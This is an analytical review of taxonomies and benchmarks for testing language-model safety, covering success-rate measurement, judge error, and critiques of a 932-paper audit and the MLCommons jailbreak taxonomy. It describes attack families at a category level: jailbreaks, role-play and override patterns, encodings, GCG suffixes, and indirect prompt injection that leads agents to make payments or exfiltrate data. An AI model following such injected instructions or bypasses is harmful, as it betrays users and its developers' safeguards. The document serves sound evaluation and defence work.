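# Attack Taxonomies for Testing Language Model Safety and the Gaps in Their Coverage

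## Attack families and the tests built from them

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or running a fraud, and some people look for ways around those refusals. An inference-time attack is an attempt to make a deployed model misbehave through its inputs or generation settings, without retraining it. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) counted 2,521 such attacks in 932 papers, after merging different names for the same attack.

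Nobody can test a model against every attack, so testers have to choose. A taxonomy helps by sorting attacks into families, which are groups of attacks that work in the same way, whatever harmful result they are meant to produce. Testers can then check which families a test set leaves out. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) say that the best-publicised styles of attack otherwise tend to dominate test collections, and a model that copes with those gets a misleadingly good score.

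### How a safety test runs

A test starts from a seed prompt, the plain harmful request. The tester applies an attack to it, sends the result to the model and collects the response. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the response is a violation. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having obtained the forbidden result:

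$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{violating responses under attack}}{\text{all responses evaluated under attack}}$$

Models sometimes answer a harmful request without any attack, so the rate of unsafe responses to attacked prompts overstates the attacks' effect unless it is compared with a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends each seed prompt to the model twice under the same settings, once plain and once in attacked form. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain prompts to 18.65% for attacked ones.

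The judge also makes mistakes, and these feed straight into the score. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a case where attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second.

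Real judges can be worse than that. Checked against human labels, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as violating. The second rate can't have held in the benchmark's own run, because even a perfectly safe model would then have had an unsafe rate of 37.9%, and the average under attack was 18.65%. The judge was presumably more accurate on the many flat refusals in the full run than on the human-labelled responses, but the published rates aren't enough to work out how much more.

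Some researchers calculate attack success rate over seed prompts rather than attempts, and count a seed as a success if any one of its responses is a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison in which one method had 392 responses per seed to succeed with and the other had one, so the two success rates measure different things.

### Hazards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

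A hazard is the kind of harm a response could cause, such as a privacy violation or a violent crime, while an attack is the method someone uses to obtain that response. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), an early comparison of attacks, listed the two separately, with 17 jailbreak techniques in six categories and 160 forbidden questions under 16 kinds of policy violation. In principle, any technique can be used with any question, so a long list of hazards is not evidence that the attacks are varied. A tester could write thousands of requests covering every harmful subject and still test only one attack family if they all used the same role-play.

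A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce content it has been trained to refuse for safety reasons. Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. For example, an application might ask a model to summarise a document that contains a line telling the model to do something else. If the model obeys that line, the injection has worked, even if the output isn't dangerous. A job applicant might hide a sentence in an application asking for a high rating, which involves no content that safety training teaches a model to refuse. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas an injection hidden in a document often harms the user.

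Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained in a blog post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Usage is still mixed. According to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of security threats, from OWASP and MITRE, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction determines what a tester should measure. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tests separately whether a model follows its main instruction and ignores an injected one, and whether it refuses harmful requests.

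### Search methods and the texts they find

A search method finds an attack, and the attack text is what the method produces. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's internal gradients to look for a suffix, usually a gibberish string of tokens, that makes a compliant answer more likely. Iyer and colleagues record GCG and the suffix as separate entries, and they place GCG in their table of attacks according to what the suffix does to a model's defences. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction more formally. They define a jailbreaking method as a process that constructs a set of transformations, and an attack instance as a single transformation that turns a prompt P into a new prompt P′.

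Whether a test runs a new search for a suffix or reuses a known one changes what its result supports. Running the search takes computing power and often access to a model's internals, while copying a suffix that somebody else found requires neither. A model that refuses a well-known old suffix has resisted only that one text, and might still fail against a suffix found by a new search against it.

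### Sampling, perturbation and prompt families

A coarse division that is useful for testing goes by what the attacker varies.

Attacks in the **sampling** family leave the request unchanged. The attacker draws many responses or changes generation settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. The 392 responses above came from an attack of this kind, which drew eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings.

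**Perturbation** alters the form of a prompt while keeping its meaning. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists word substitution, paraphrase, slight misspellings and changes to individual tokens. A textbook chapter on red teaming (the practice of probing a system for failures), Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, defines the space of perturbations of a prompt x as

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \epsilon,\ \text{sem}(x') = \text{sem}(x)\}$$

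Here d measures how far the new version is from the original, ε is the largest distance allowed, and sem stands for meaning. This definition is stricter than common usage, since the chapter's examples of perturbation include prompt injection and conversations that escalate over several turns, neither of which keeps the meaning fixed. Encoded requests are a borderline case. Maple and colleagues put encodings in a separate category from perturbation in the MLCommons taxonomy. But if attacks are classified by what varies, an encoded request is a perturbation, because decoding it recovers the same request.

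**Prompt families** change the framing, role or instructions around a request, so the model faces a different situation as well as different wording. The attacker may present the request as part of a story, give the model a character to play, or tell it that earlier rules no longer apply.

Real attacks combine these families. Best-of-N, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend as a baseline, uses both sampling and perturbation, because it applies a new random perturbation each time it draws a response. The MLCommons benchmark assigns every attack to one leaf, the most specific category in its taxonomy, according to the attack's dominant mechanism. Each attack is therefore counted only once, but a role-play written in misspelt words would be recorded as role-play, and the tally would not include the misspelling.

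### How a 2024 survey divided the field

An early scheme by Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, split inference-time attacks into three classes. Red-team attacks are harmful instructions that an ordinary user might type. Template-based attacks put such an instruction into a reusable wrapper. In neural prompt-to-prompt attacks, a second model rewrites each instruction individually, often over several rounds.

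The first class is what testers would now call a set of seed prompts, so only the other two cover ways of altering a prompt. Dong and colleagues then divide the templates by whether people found them by hand or by automatic optimisation. This separates texts that look alike. AutoDAN, for instance, automatically evolves handwritten jailbreak templates, and its output reads much like the originals but belongs to the other subclass. The scheme also groups requests in Morse code with requests inside a story under "domain shifting", although the first changes the form of the request and the second its framing. It has no class for drawing many responses to one prompt.

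These choices were understandable because the survey appeared when the literature was young. It is useful for learning how researchers invent attacks, but much less useful for finding out what kinds of attack a model has already faced. Not all later surveys use finer categories. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) concentrates on two types of attack at this stage, jailbreaking and prompt injection.

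### Coverage and depth

Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that a test set exercises. Depth is how thoroughly it tests one family, in variants, repeated samples and attacker budget. A toy table shows how much the two can differ. Its rows are the three families and its columns are four hazards, giving twelve cells. A test set exercises a cell if it includes at least one attempt of that kind. In the sampling row, an attempt is a plain request that the tester sends several times or under changed settings. Set A has 1,000 prompts and Set B has 12. Each entry gives the number of prompts in A, then in B.

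| | Fraud | Weapons | Privacy | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Perturbation | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Prompt families | 600 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 400 / 1 |

Set A covers two of the twelve cells, or 17%, while Set B covers all twelve. A model could pass all thousand of Set A's prompts and still fail when someone misspells a request or repeats it twenty times. Set A would also miss any weakness involving weapons or privacy. Real test sets have similar gaps. Iyer and colleagues found that three leading benchmarks together cover at most 25% of the cells in a larger table.

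Set B has the opposite problem because it makes only one attempt in each cell. If one attempt in twenty would succeed in some cell, B's attempt will usually fail and the tester will see a clean result. At the 95% confidence level, 400 failed attempts rule out a success rate above about 0.75%, while one failed attempt rules out only a rate above 95%. This calculation assumes independent attempts, so 400 light rewrites of one template are much weaker evidence. B can reveal a gross failure anywhere in the table, but its clean results provide almost no evidence of safety.

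A tester with a fixed budget has to trade the range of attacks against their difficulty. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford chapter, 50 hours of testing could be split among 50 people who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks, or among five experts who each spend ten hours on a single category. The first plan represents the range of possible attacks better, while the second produces the harder attacks that separate a strong model from a very strong one. The chapter proposes a calibrated item bank, a large pool of attacks whose difficulty testers have already estimated by trying them on a sample of models. Testers can then draw evenly from all the categories for a broad screening, and draw hard items from a few of them for a deeper test.

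A coverage figure also depends on which categories its author counts. Set A covers 17% of the cells, a third of the families and half of the hazards. The MLCommons benchmark covers all eight categories in its taxonomy, with at least one attack from each, but not all seventeen leaves.

A test set can cover every category in its taxonomy and still have a gap if the taxonomy leaves out a family of attacks. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, combines each of 60 harmful questions with each of 11 attack methods to make 660 prompts. Its stated aim is to cover existing types of jailbreak comprehensively, but it excludes attacks that work through generation settings, such as those for sampling, as unsuitable for this kind of dataset. The exclusion is understandable, since a set of prompts can't represent an attack that doesn't change the prompt.

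## An audit of six benchmarks against 932 papers

In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks published a taxonomy of inference-time attacks with 507 leaves and used it to check what six public benchmarks test. They used 932 papers, at least six times as many as any comparable survey they cite. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on jailbreaks and one kind of prompt injection, and that none includes attacks designed to slow down or exhaust a service. That finding holds up well, but several of the claims around it conflict with the paper's tables, and the headline figure of 25% coverage depends heavily on how they drew their table.

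### From 6,366 mentions to 507 leaves

The papers came from Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, an online index of research. Iyer and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every specific, named inference-time attack in each paper and to leave out defences, metrics, broad category names and attacks on training. The model returned 6,366 mentions from 863 papers and none from the other 69.

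Many of these mentions were the same attack under different names. The suffix-search method GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259. The researchers merged such variants, partly by using more than 50 hand-made clusters of aliases, and wrote rules to keep specific attacks like GCG separate from general terms like "gradient-based". That left 2,521 attack groups, a reduction of 60%.

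Some of GCG's 29 names may differ only in spelling or abbreviation, so researchers didn't necessarily reinvent the attack 29 times. But a tester who picks attacks from the literature by name could still include GCG several times and think the test set is varied.

The researchers then assigned each group to a leaf. Names alone were enough to match fewer than 5% of the groups. For the rest, Gemini compared the attack's description with a catalogue of leaves and chose the closest. In all, 2,360 groups were matched. The researchers reviewed the remaining 161 and dropped them, mostly because they were not attacks or fell outside the scope.

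People, rather than the model, designed the hierarchy. It has 430 leaves for types of attack: 316 for jailbreaking, 47 for prompt injection, 35 for information disclosure, 26 for service disruption and 6 for manipulation of the decoding process. Another 77 leaves hold search methods. Sixty leaves hold ten or more attacks each, and the largest, for adversarial changes to images, holds 126.

At the other extreme, 106 leaves contain no attack from the corpus. The team added these from the wider security literature and its own reasoning about threats. One is for instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Such placeholders make sense in a checklist, because testers want to think of an attack before somebody publishes it. But they make up a fifth of the 507 leaves, so the total partly depends on how many possibilities one team thought of, and so does any percentage of leaves.

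### How far the sorting can be trusted

Iyer and colleagues report that two experts checked 200 of Gemini's assignments and found 184 correct (92.0%, 95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the right branch but the wrong leaf. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, where 11 of 15 assignments were correct.

According to an appendix, one expert accepted 92% of the model's choices and the other accepted 72%, which makes the headline figure of 92% look less secure. The stricter expert usually wanted a more specific leaf in the same branch. That matters little for the large categories, but it matters a good deal for anyone who uses the leaves as a checklist.

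The researchers also measured how often the experts chose the same category on 115 attacks that they labelled separately. Raw agreement can flatter the labellers, because two people sorting at random will sometimes coincide, especially if there are few categories or one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts agreed on the leaf for 70.4% of attacks, and kappa was 0.70. The two numbers are almost equal because chance agreement is tiny with 507 leaves. Agreement on the 24 cells in the audit's table was 86.1% and kappa was 0.84, which implies chance agreement of about 13%.

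These values are respectable, but kappa doesn't correct for the fact that both experts were reviewing the same suggestion from Gemini. People who see a plausible answer tend to accept it, so the experts would probably have agreed less if each had searched the catalogue from scratch.

Iyer and colleagues give no kappa for the simpler question of whether the model's choice was right or wrong. They cite a known paradox in which kappa is low despite high agreement because nearly every item gets the same verdict. The experts' different standards are a more basic problem. If one expert accepts 92% of a set of items and the other accepts 72%, they can agree on at most 80% of them. Chance alone would give about 68% agreement, so kappa could not exceed 0.37.

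A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-sorted the 200 attacks and chose the same leaf as Gemini 63.0% of the time, the same cell 80.5%, and the same row of the table 94.5%. The row assignments are therefore dependable, but many of the leaf assignments could have been different.

To estimate how many attacks Gemini had missed, an expert read 13 papers. Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks described in them, a recall of 89.4%, and had invented none. The sample is small, and for eight of the papers the expert checked Gemini's list instead of making one without seeing it. All nine missed attacks were lesser known, although the papers described them as fully as the famous attacks in the same paragraphs. This kind of error is especially harmful in a study that looks for neglected attacks. It does not affect the benchmark audit directly, because the researchers used the benchmarks' documentation to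 place them in the table by hand.

### Four targets and six techniques

The taxonomy's branches follow how researchers write about attacks. For the audit, Iyer and colleagues re-sorted all 507 leaves into a table with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the defence the attack bypasses.

The rows come from STRIDE, a software security checklist named for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Four of these become targets in the taxonomy. Tampering becomes bypassing a model's safety training, elevation of privilege becomes hijacking its system and tools, information disclosure becomes exfiltrating data, and denial of service becomes disrupting the service. The taxonomy omits spoofing and repudiation (denying that one did something) as irrelevant to inference-time attacks.

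The checklist's categories fit attacks on language models only loosely. Tampering normally means altering data or code, and a jailbreak need not alter either. Treating spoofing as irrelevant is also debatable, since an injected instruction is often disguised as a message from the user. But the checklist does require a row for attacks on availability, which someone working only from jailbreak papers could easily forget.

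The top two rows differ in whether the model produces text or takes an action. If an attack succeeds when the model outputs the source code of malware, the attack is a safety bypass. If the model has to run that code, call a tool or write a file, the attack is a hijacking. This distinction is practical because content filters protect against harmful text, while access controls and sandboxes protect against harmful actions.

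For each column, the authors name the ideal defence that would make the technique useless.

| Technique | Defence that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always respects the priority of its instructions |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that correctly decodes every disguised form of text |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well on text, images and sound |
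| Indirect injection | A model that never confuses outside data with its user's or developer's instructions |
| Model internals | Protections built into the model's architecture |

The table classifies search methods by the texts they find. It puts GCG under safety bypass and obfuscation on the grounds that its suffixes get past input filters.

The rule is sensible, but applying it to suffixes is doubtful. A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words, so there is nothing to decode. The suffix might still push a model that could read every cipher towards complying, so under the rule it does not belong under obfuscation. Claude and Gemini had similar difficulties with this column. When they agreed on the row but not the technique, their most common disagreements were between persuasion and obfuscation and between instructional attacks and obfuscation.

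### What the benchmarks contain

The audit concentrates on three benchmarks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful requests, which they call behaviours, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. The requests cover seven kinds of harm, from cybercrime to copyright violation, and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a broad benchmark, but by breadth they meant a wide variety of harmful behaviours.

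HarmBench makes the target model pick the most likely token at each step, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. It therefore cannot test repeated sampling. The audit's table doesn't show this omission because it has no column for sampling.

The HarmBench results are a good reason to test several techniques. No model resisted all the attacks well, and every attack did badly against at least one model. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model specifically to resist GCG. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against that model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which was already fairly robust. The training helped less against PAIR and TAP, in which a second model rewrites the request, and against a method that generates prompts from earlier examples. The audit doesn't put any of these three in the same column as GCG, so its columns seem to mark some real differences, even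 if GCG is in the wrong one.

The other two benchmarks test agents, which are models that can use tools such as an email account or a bank account. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 ordinary user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions harm the user directly, for example by making a payment or unlocking a door, and 32 steal data. Each case begins just after the agent has fetched outside content containing the attacker's instruction, and the benchmark tests what the agent does next.

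Zhan and colleagues ran every case in two forms, once with the bare instruction and once with a fixed sentence in front to reinforce it. The added sentence raised the success rate against a GPT-4 agent from 24% to 47%, which suggests that wording matters a great deal. Yet the 1,054 cases differ mainly in what the attacker wants and where the instruction appears, and hardly at all in how the attacker persuades the agent.

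Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, had agents carry out whole tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives

$$(40 \times 6) + (21 \times 5) + (20 \times 7) + (16 \times 9) = 629$$

security cases. A program then inspects the final state of the setting, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. They designed AgentDojo so that others could extend it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 combinations. Extra pairings add depth, but they would not fill a new cell in the audit's table unless they brought a new target or technique.

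The remaining three benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, are all jailbreak tests. According to Iyer and colleagues, they cover no cells beyond those that HarmBench covers.

### Six cells out of 24, or four-fifths of the leaves

The researchers placed each benchmark by matching its attack methods to leaves and looking up those leaves' cells. The agent benchmarks' attacks often had no matching leaf, so the researchers placed those benchmarks by mechanism and attacker's goal. A benchmark fully covers a cell if it runs at least five methods in it or has a dedicated suite for it, and partially covers it if it runs one to four. The table below gives the number of leaves in each cell, with H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

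| | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partial) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partial) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Six of the 24 cells (25%) have some coverage, or four (17%) without the two partial cells. Coverage is much higher when measured by leaves. The six cells hold 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 leaves, about 80%. Dropping the partial cells leaves 278, or 55%. Iyer and colleagues report how dropping the partial cells changes the share of cells covered, but not the share of leaves.

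They prefer the lower figure, and their reasons are partly convincing. They are right that a category may have few leaves because researchers have neglected it, and that counting leaves would then reward benchmarks that leave it out too. They are also right that a company worried about attackers running up its computing bill gains nothing from another hundred jailbreak tests.

Counting cells does not measure the importance of threats. Every cell gets the same weight, whether it has 125 leaves (safety bypass by obfuscation), one leaf (service disruption by obfuscation) or none. Measuring danger would require data on how often attackers use each technique and how much damage results, which the audit lacks.

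The percentage also depends on how the rows and columns are divided. Merging all the columns would make it 75%, because three of the four targets have some coverage. Splitting rows or columns can also raise the percentage, contrary to the paper's claim that it can only lower it. Suppose safety bypass were split into two rows, one for cybercrime and one for other harms. HarmBench has requests of both kinds, so it would cover four cells in each row, and total coverage would rise to ten cells out of 30, or 33%. The service disruption row has no dedicated attacks in any of the six benchmarks regardless of these choices, which is more informative than any percentage.

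The 80% also overstates the share of leaves that have been tested, because it counts every leaf in a cell if any benchmark tests anything in that cell. HarmBench lists about 20 methods, and if each exercises one leaf, as in the audit's mapping, they test at most 20 of the 364 leaves in its four cells. Generously crediting the two agent benchmarks with all 45 leaves in system hijacking by indirect injection brings the total to 65 of 507, or 13%. The true figure might be somewhat different, because HarmBench includes a collection of handwritten jailbreaks that could span several leaves, but it would still be far below 80%.

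Iyer and colleagues give HarmBench full coverage of obfuscation because it includes GCG and similar searches for token strings, AutoDAN, and an attack called PGD. None of these disguises the request as a cipher or an encoding, so a model could pass them all without being tested on an encoded request. AutoDAN produces readable jailbreak templates, so under the paper's own rule about outputs it should be classed with handwritten templates under persuasion. PGD alters the pixels of an image, which sounds like a cross-modal attack. AdvBench also gets full coverage of obfuscation, with only one method.

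Of the 98 leaves outside the covered cells, the paper emphasises the 53 in the service disruption row or the model internals column. It says less about the other 45, which include attacks in which a user talks an agent into misusing its tools or tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions. Existing benchmarks could test many of these 45 by adding new prompts and goals. Service disruption is harder to add because it requires new measurements, such as tokens and time used, for which the paper sketches a specification.

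### Claims that the tables don't support

InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, as Iyer and colleagues' coverage table shows, and HarmBench shares no cell with either. Iyer and colleagues are therefore wrong to write repeatedly that their three main benchmarks have no overlapping cells. The overlap is useful because a result from InjecAgent's single-step cases can be compared with one from AgentDojo's full tasks.

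One of those shared cells, information exfiltration by indirect injection, contains no leaves. The paper describes it as a gap in the literature, yet InjecAgent alone has 32 × 17 = 544 cases there. The mismatch probably arises because stealing data through an agent requires the agent to act, so the leaves for such attacks were filed under hijacking, while the benchmark cases were classified by the attacker's goal. If the benchmarks followed the same rule as the leaves, coverage would fall to five of the 24 cells, or five of the 19 that contain any leaves (26%).

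Other empty cells have similar problems. The paper says that service disruption by cross-modal means is absent from the literature, but its appendix mentions a video attack of exactly this kind in the corpus, filed under a neighbouring cell. Its discussion of trends also says that no benchmark covers the growing categories of system hijacking and information exfiltration, although these are the two rows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo test.

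Service disruption has a novelty rate of 34.3% in the paper's table, below information disclosure at 39.6% and decoding manipulation at 41.5%, although the paper's conclusion says it has the highest rate. The rate is the number of attacks that papers introduced as new, divided by the number of times any paper mentioned an attack in that category, so a few famous attacks can give a category a low rate even if it has many new ones. Dividing by distinct attack groups instead puts service disruption last of the six categories, with 46 new attacks out of 103 groups, or 45%, and prompt injection first, with 55%. Novelty adds little to the case for testing service disruption, which is that such attacks exist and benchmarks omit them.

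Even the claim of zero coverage for that row needs a qualification, because Iyer and colleagues go too far when they say that none of the six benchmarks records whether answers remain correct. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues measure how often an agent still completes the user's task while under attack, and they say this can indicate resistance to denial of service. Most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points on this measure. However, AgentDojo's attacks have other goals, so the benchmark doesn't test deliberate disruption.

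Some of the attacks in the model internals column fit poorly with the audit's scope. Iyer and colleagues define inference-time attacks as "requiring no access to the training pipeline or model weights", but this column includes steering the activations inside a running model and removing the internal direction that produces refusals, neither of which is possible through a chat window. They admit in an appendix that a stricter definition would exclude these attacks. Yet they use such attacks, including changes to a model's weights, to show how serious the gap is, even though they exclude weight changes elsewhere as belonging to the training phase.

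GCG needs a model's internals only during the search, but steering activations requires control of the machine that runs the model, and an attacker with that control could usually retrain the model too. This part of the column therefore matters to developers who release their weights, but hardly at all to a company whose customers reach its model over the internet. Other attacks in the column work through ordinary input, such as a short prefix that makes a routing system send queries to a model it would not otherwise have chosen. By the paper's count, only six of the 507 leaves need access to weights or hardware, so most of the column's 33 leaves would remain under a stricter definition.

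### The database behind the corpus

All 932 papers came through one database, and Iyer and colleagues note that it publishes no formal criteria for including a paper. Promptfoo says that new papers enter a queue and that a person reviews and approves each one, but it doesn't explain the grounds for approval. It also says that recent papers may be missing.

The collection leans strongly towards jailbreaks. By 9 September 2026, Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* had grown to 985 entries, and its *Jailbreak* page listed 704 tagged as jailbreaks. The tag is broad and includes a paper about models that refuse harmless requests. According to Promptfoo's *Research Data API* page, none of the findings has been independently verified, so the success rates in the entries are the original researchers' own figures.

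If the database over-represents jailbreak papers, other attacks have received a larger share of research attention than the corpus suggests. The authors conclude the opposite, arguing that any selection bias would strengthen their case because the rare categories must be even more neglected than they appear. The bias could strengthen a different claim. If the database has missed papers on service disruption, there may be more untested attacks than the taxonomy lists.

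An independent survey of attacks on agents suggests that the database misses a lot. The survey cites 26 papers within the database's scope, but only 8 of them were in the corpus. Iyer and colleagues reply that the taxonomy has a leaf for every technique in the 18 missing papers, because other papers in the corpus had cited them. This gives some reassurance about the broad categories, but it is a fairly weak test because some leaves are wide enough to hold dozens of different attacks.

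## How MLCommons built its jailbreak taxonomy

MLCommons built a taxonomy with 17 leaves, far fewer than Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy has, to decide which attacks to include in its own test. Iyer and colleagues used theirs to check tests that others had already built. MLCommons published its taxonomy in February 2026 as version 0.7 of its jailbreak work, along with a method for using it. Version 0.7 does not rank models, and MLCommons (2026) said in its announcement that it was not a benchmark release.

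Maple and colleagues tested representative attacks while writing the taxonomy, but they withheld comparative results because they had not analysed how the judge's errors varied across kinds of attack. A judge that is accurate on average can still miss most violations in one family of attacks, which would make models look resistant to that family when they aren't.

### Three faults in earlier tests

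Goel, Parrish and colleagues introduced the consortium's first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in *AILuminate Security* in October 2025. The benchmark grouped its attacks under mostly descriptive or ad hoc labels. Users could see how much a model's safety declined under attack, but they had trouble telling which kinds of manipulation the model resisted.

Maple and colleagues identify three faults in tests of this sort. First, testers often don't explain why they chose some attacks and left out others, so an auditor can't judge whether the selection is fair. Second, role-play and other well-known styles crowd out encodings, rewordings and attacks that depend on how a prompt is arranged. A model's score can then improve from one year to the next merely because the mix of attacks has changed. Third, categories overlap. If a prompt fits two of them, different labellers will file it differently,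 and two organisations can use the same label for quite different collections of prompts.

MLCommons cites earlier surveys for its claim that well-known styles such as role-play crowd out other jailbreaks. The audit by Iyer and colleagues supports this claim only indirectly, because it found that jailbreaks crowd out other kinds of attack.

### Six requirements

To avoid these faults, Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that testers can build a benchmark on.

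| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Include only manipulation of a single prompt | Testers can't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the training data or a connected tool |
| Make the top-level division by mechanism | A label like "policy evasion" lumps encodings together with rewordings and hides which defence failed |
| Put each attack instance in exactly one leaf | One prompt counts in several categories and inflates coverage |
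| Divide each branch by a single criterion | Some branches split by intent and others by format, so a new attack has no clear place |
| Base each category on attacks that testers can run | Categories like "indirect reasoning abuse" stay too abstract to test |
| Span the main families of attack | A benchmark full of role-play misses the methods behind many real failures |

MLCommons scored eight earlier taxonomies of prompt attacks against this list. None met more than three of the requirements, while its own taxonomy met all six. This result is less impressive than it sounds because MLCommons derived the requirements partly from the weaknesses of earlier taxonomies and partly from the needs of its own benchmark, so a taxonomy designed to fit the list was bound to do well on it.

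Even so, the sixth tick is doubtful, because the requirement lists translation among the strategies a taxonomy should cover, but the scope statement excludes multilingual and cross-lingual attacks.

### From a question to a stable tree

The construction method has eleven stages and comes from research on information systems, especially work by Nickerson and colleagues. In the first stage, Maple and colleagues limit the scope to an outsider who sends one text prompt to a deployed model and has no access to its weights, training data or hidden instructions.

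MLCommons then chose a single organising question, which Nickerson and colleagues call a meta-characteristic: how does the attacker manipulate the prompt so that the model breaks its safety rules? Every branch of the taxonomy must describe a way of doing this, and attacks are not classified by the attacker's motives or the harm they intend. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks along two dimensions, target and technique, but MLCommons used a single tree so that each attack would belong in only one place.

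The team searched four academic databases, curated GitHub repositories and online lists of attacks for English-language sources from 2015 to 2025. It included the informal lists because several influential jailbreaks circulated among practitioners before they appeared in indexed publications. It screened the sources in the style of PRISMA, a standard for systematic reviews under which researchers fix their search terms in advance and account for the sources they discard. The team classified reusable kinds of attack, such as a recurring template or a type of misspelling, rather than individual prompts.

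The MLCommons security group can also fast-track an attack that suddenly becomes prominent if it agrees that the attack has had substantial press coverage, has spread quickly among practitioners or has attracted interest from benchmarking or standards bodies. This fits oddly with a method meant to stop famous attacks from crowding out obscure ones, but a benchmark that ignored a widely discussed attack would be hard to defend. The team also documents these cases separately from the main sample.

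Maple and colleagues set their stopping rules before they drafted the tree. They would stop when a full pass through the collected attacks met all of these conditions:

- no branch needed adding, splitting or merging
- no two branches described the same mechanism
- every leaf had at least one real attack
- every attack fitted exactly one leaf

They also required the tree to stay small enough to use, with distinctions that practitioners would understand.

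Because of the rule against empty leaves, this tree has none of the placeholders for undocumented attacks that Iyer and colleagues included in theirs.

The rule that every attack must fit one leaf is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the team left out the cases that were hard to place. It excluded sources that gave too little detail for unambiguous placement, and it set aside prompts that combine techniques with no clearly dominant one.

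The top-down draft began with four families, drawn from earlier taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge. At each branching point, the team wrote an "axis sentence", which states the one criterion that separates the branches below. In the bottom-up revision, the team placed every collected attack in the draft and flagged any that fitted two leaves, fitted none, or turned a leaf into a catch-all. It first tried to fix each problem by tightening a definition, and changed the tree only if that failed. After every change, it placed the whole collection again.

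If an attack still didn't fit the taxonomy, the team would propose a new branch, look for other attacks that used the same trick, and keep the branch only if they found some. The paper gives the example of a possible branch for attacks that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in.

The draft and the finished taxonomy have the same four top-level families. This may be because the draft was good, but people who start with four categories, and adjust the definitions before changing the categories, will tend to conclude that four are enough.

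### Four families and eight categories

| Family | Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain perturbations | Edits one prompt by hand, by altering characters or replacing words with close equivalents |
| Perturbation | Transfer text perturbations | Uses automated rewriting or repeated trials to find changes that work on many prompts |
| Encoding Abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Writes the request in a code, or disguises it with unusual or invisible characters |
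| Encoding Abuse | Wrappers and schemas | Puts the request inside a structured format, such as a data file |
| Overt Carriers | Direct override patterns | Openly tells the model to disregard its rules |
| Overt Carriers | Role-play and template jailbreaks | Gives the model a character to play or a ready-made set of alternative rules |
| Composition & Ordering | Content framing and deception | Surrounds the harmful request with harmless-looking context |
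| Composition & Ordering | Fragment assembly | Splits the request into pieces for the model to recombine, or searches for an arrangement that works |

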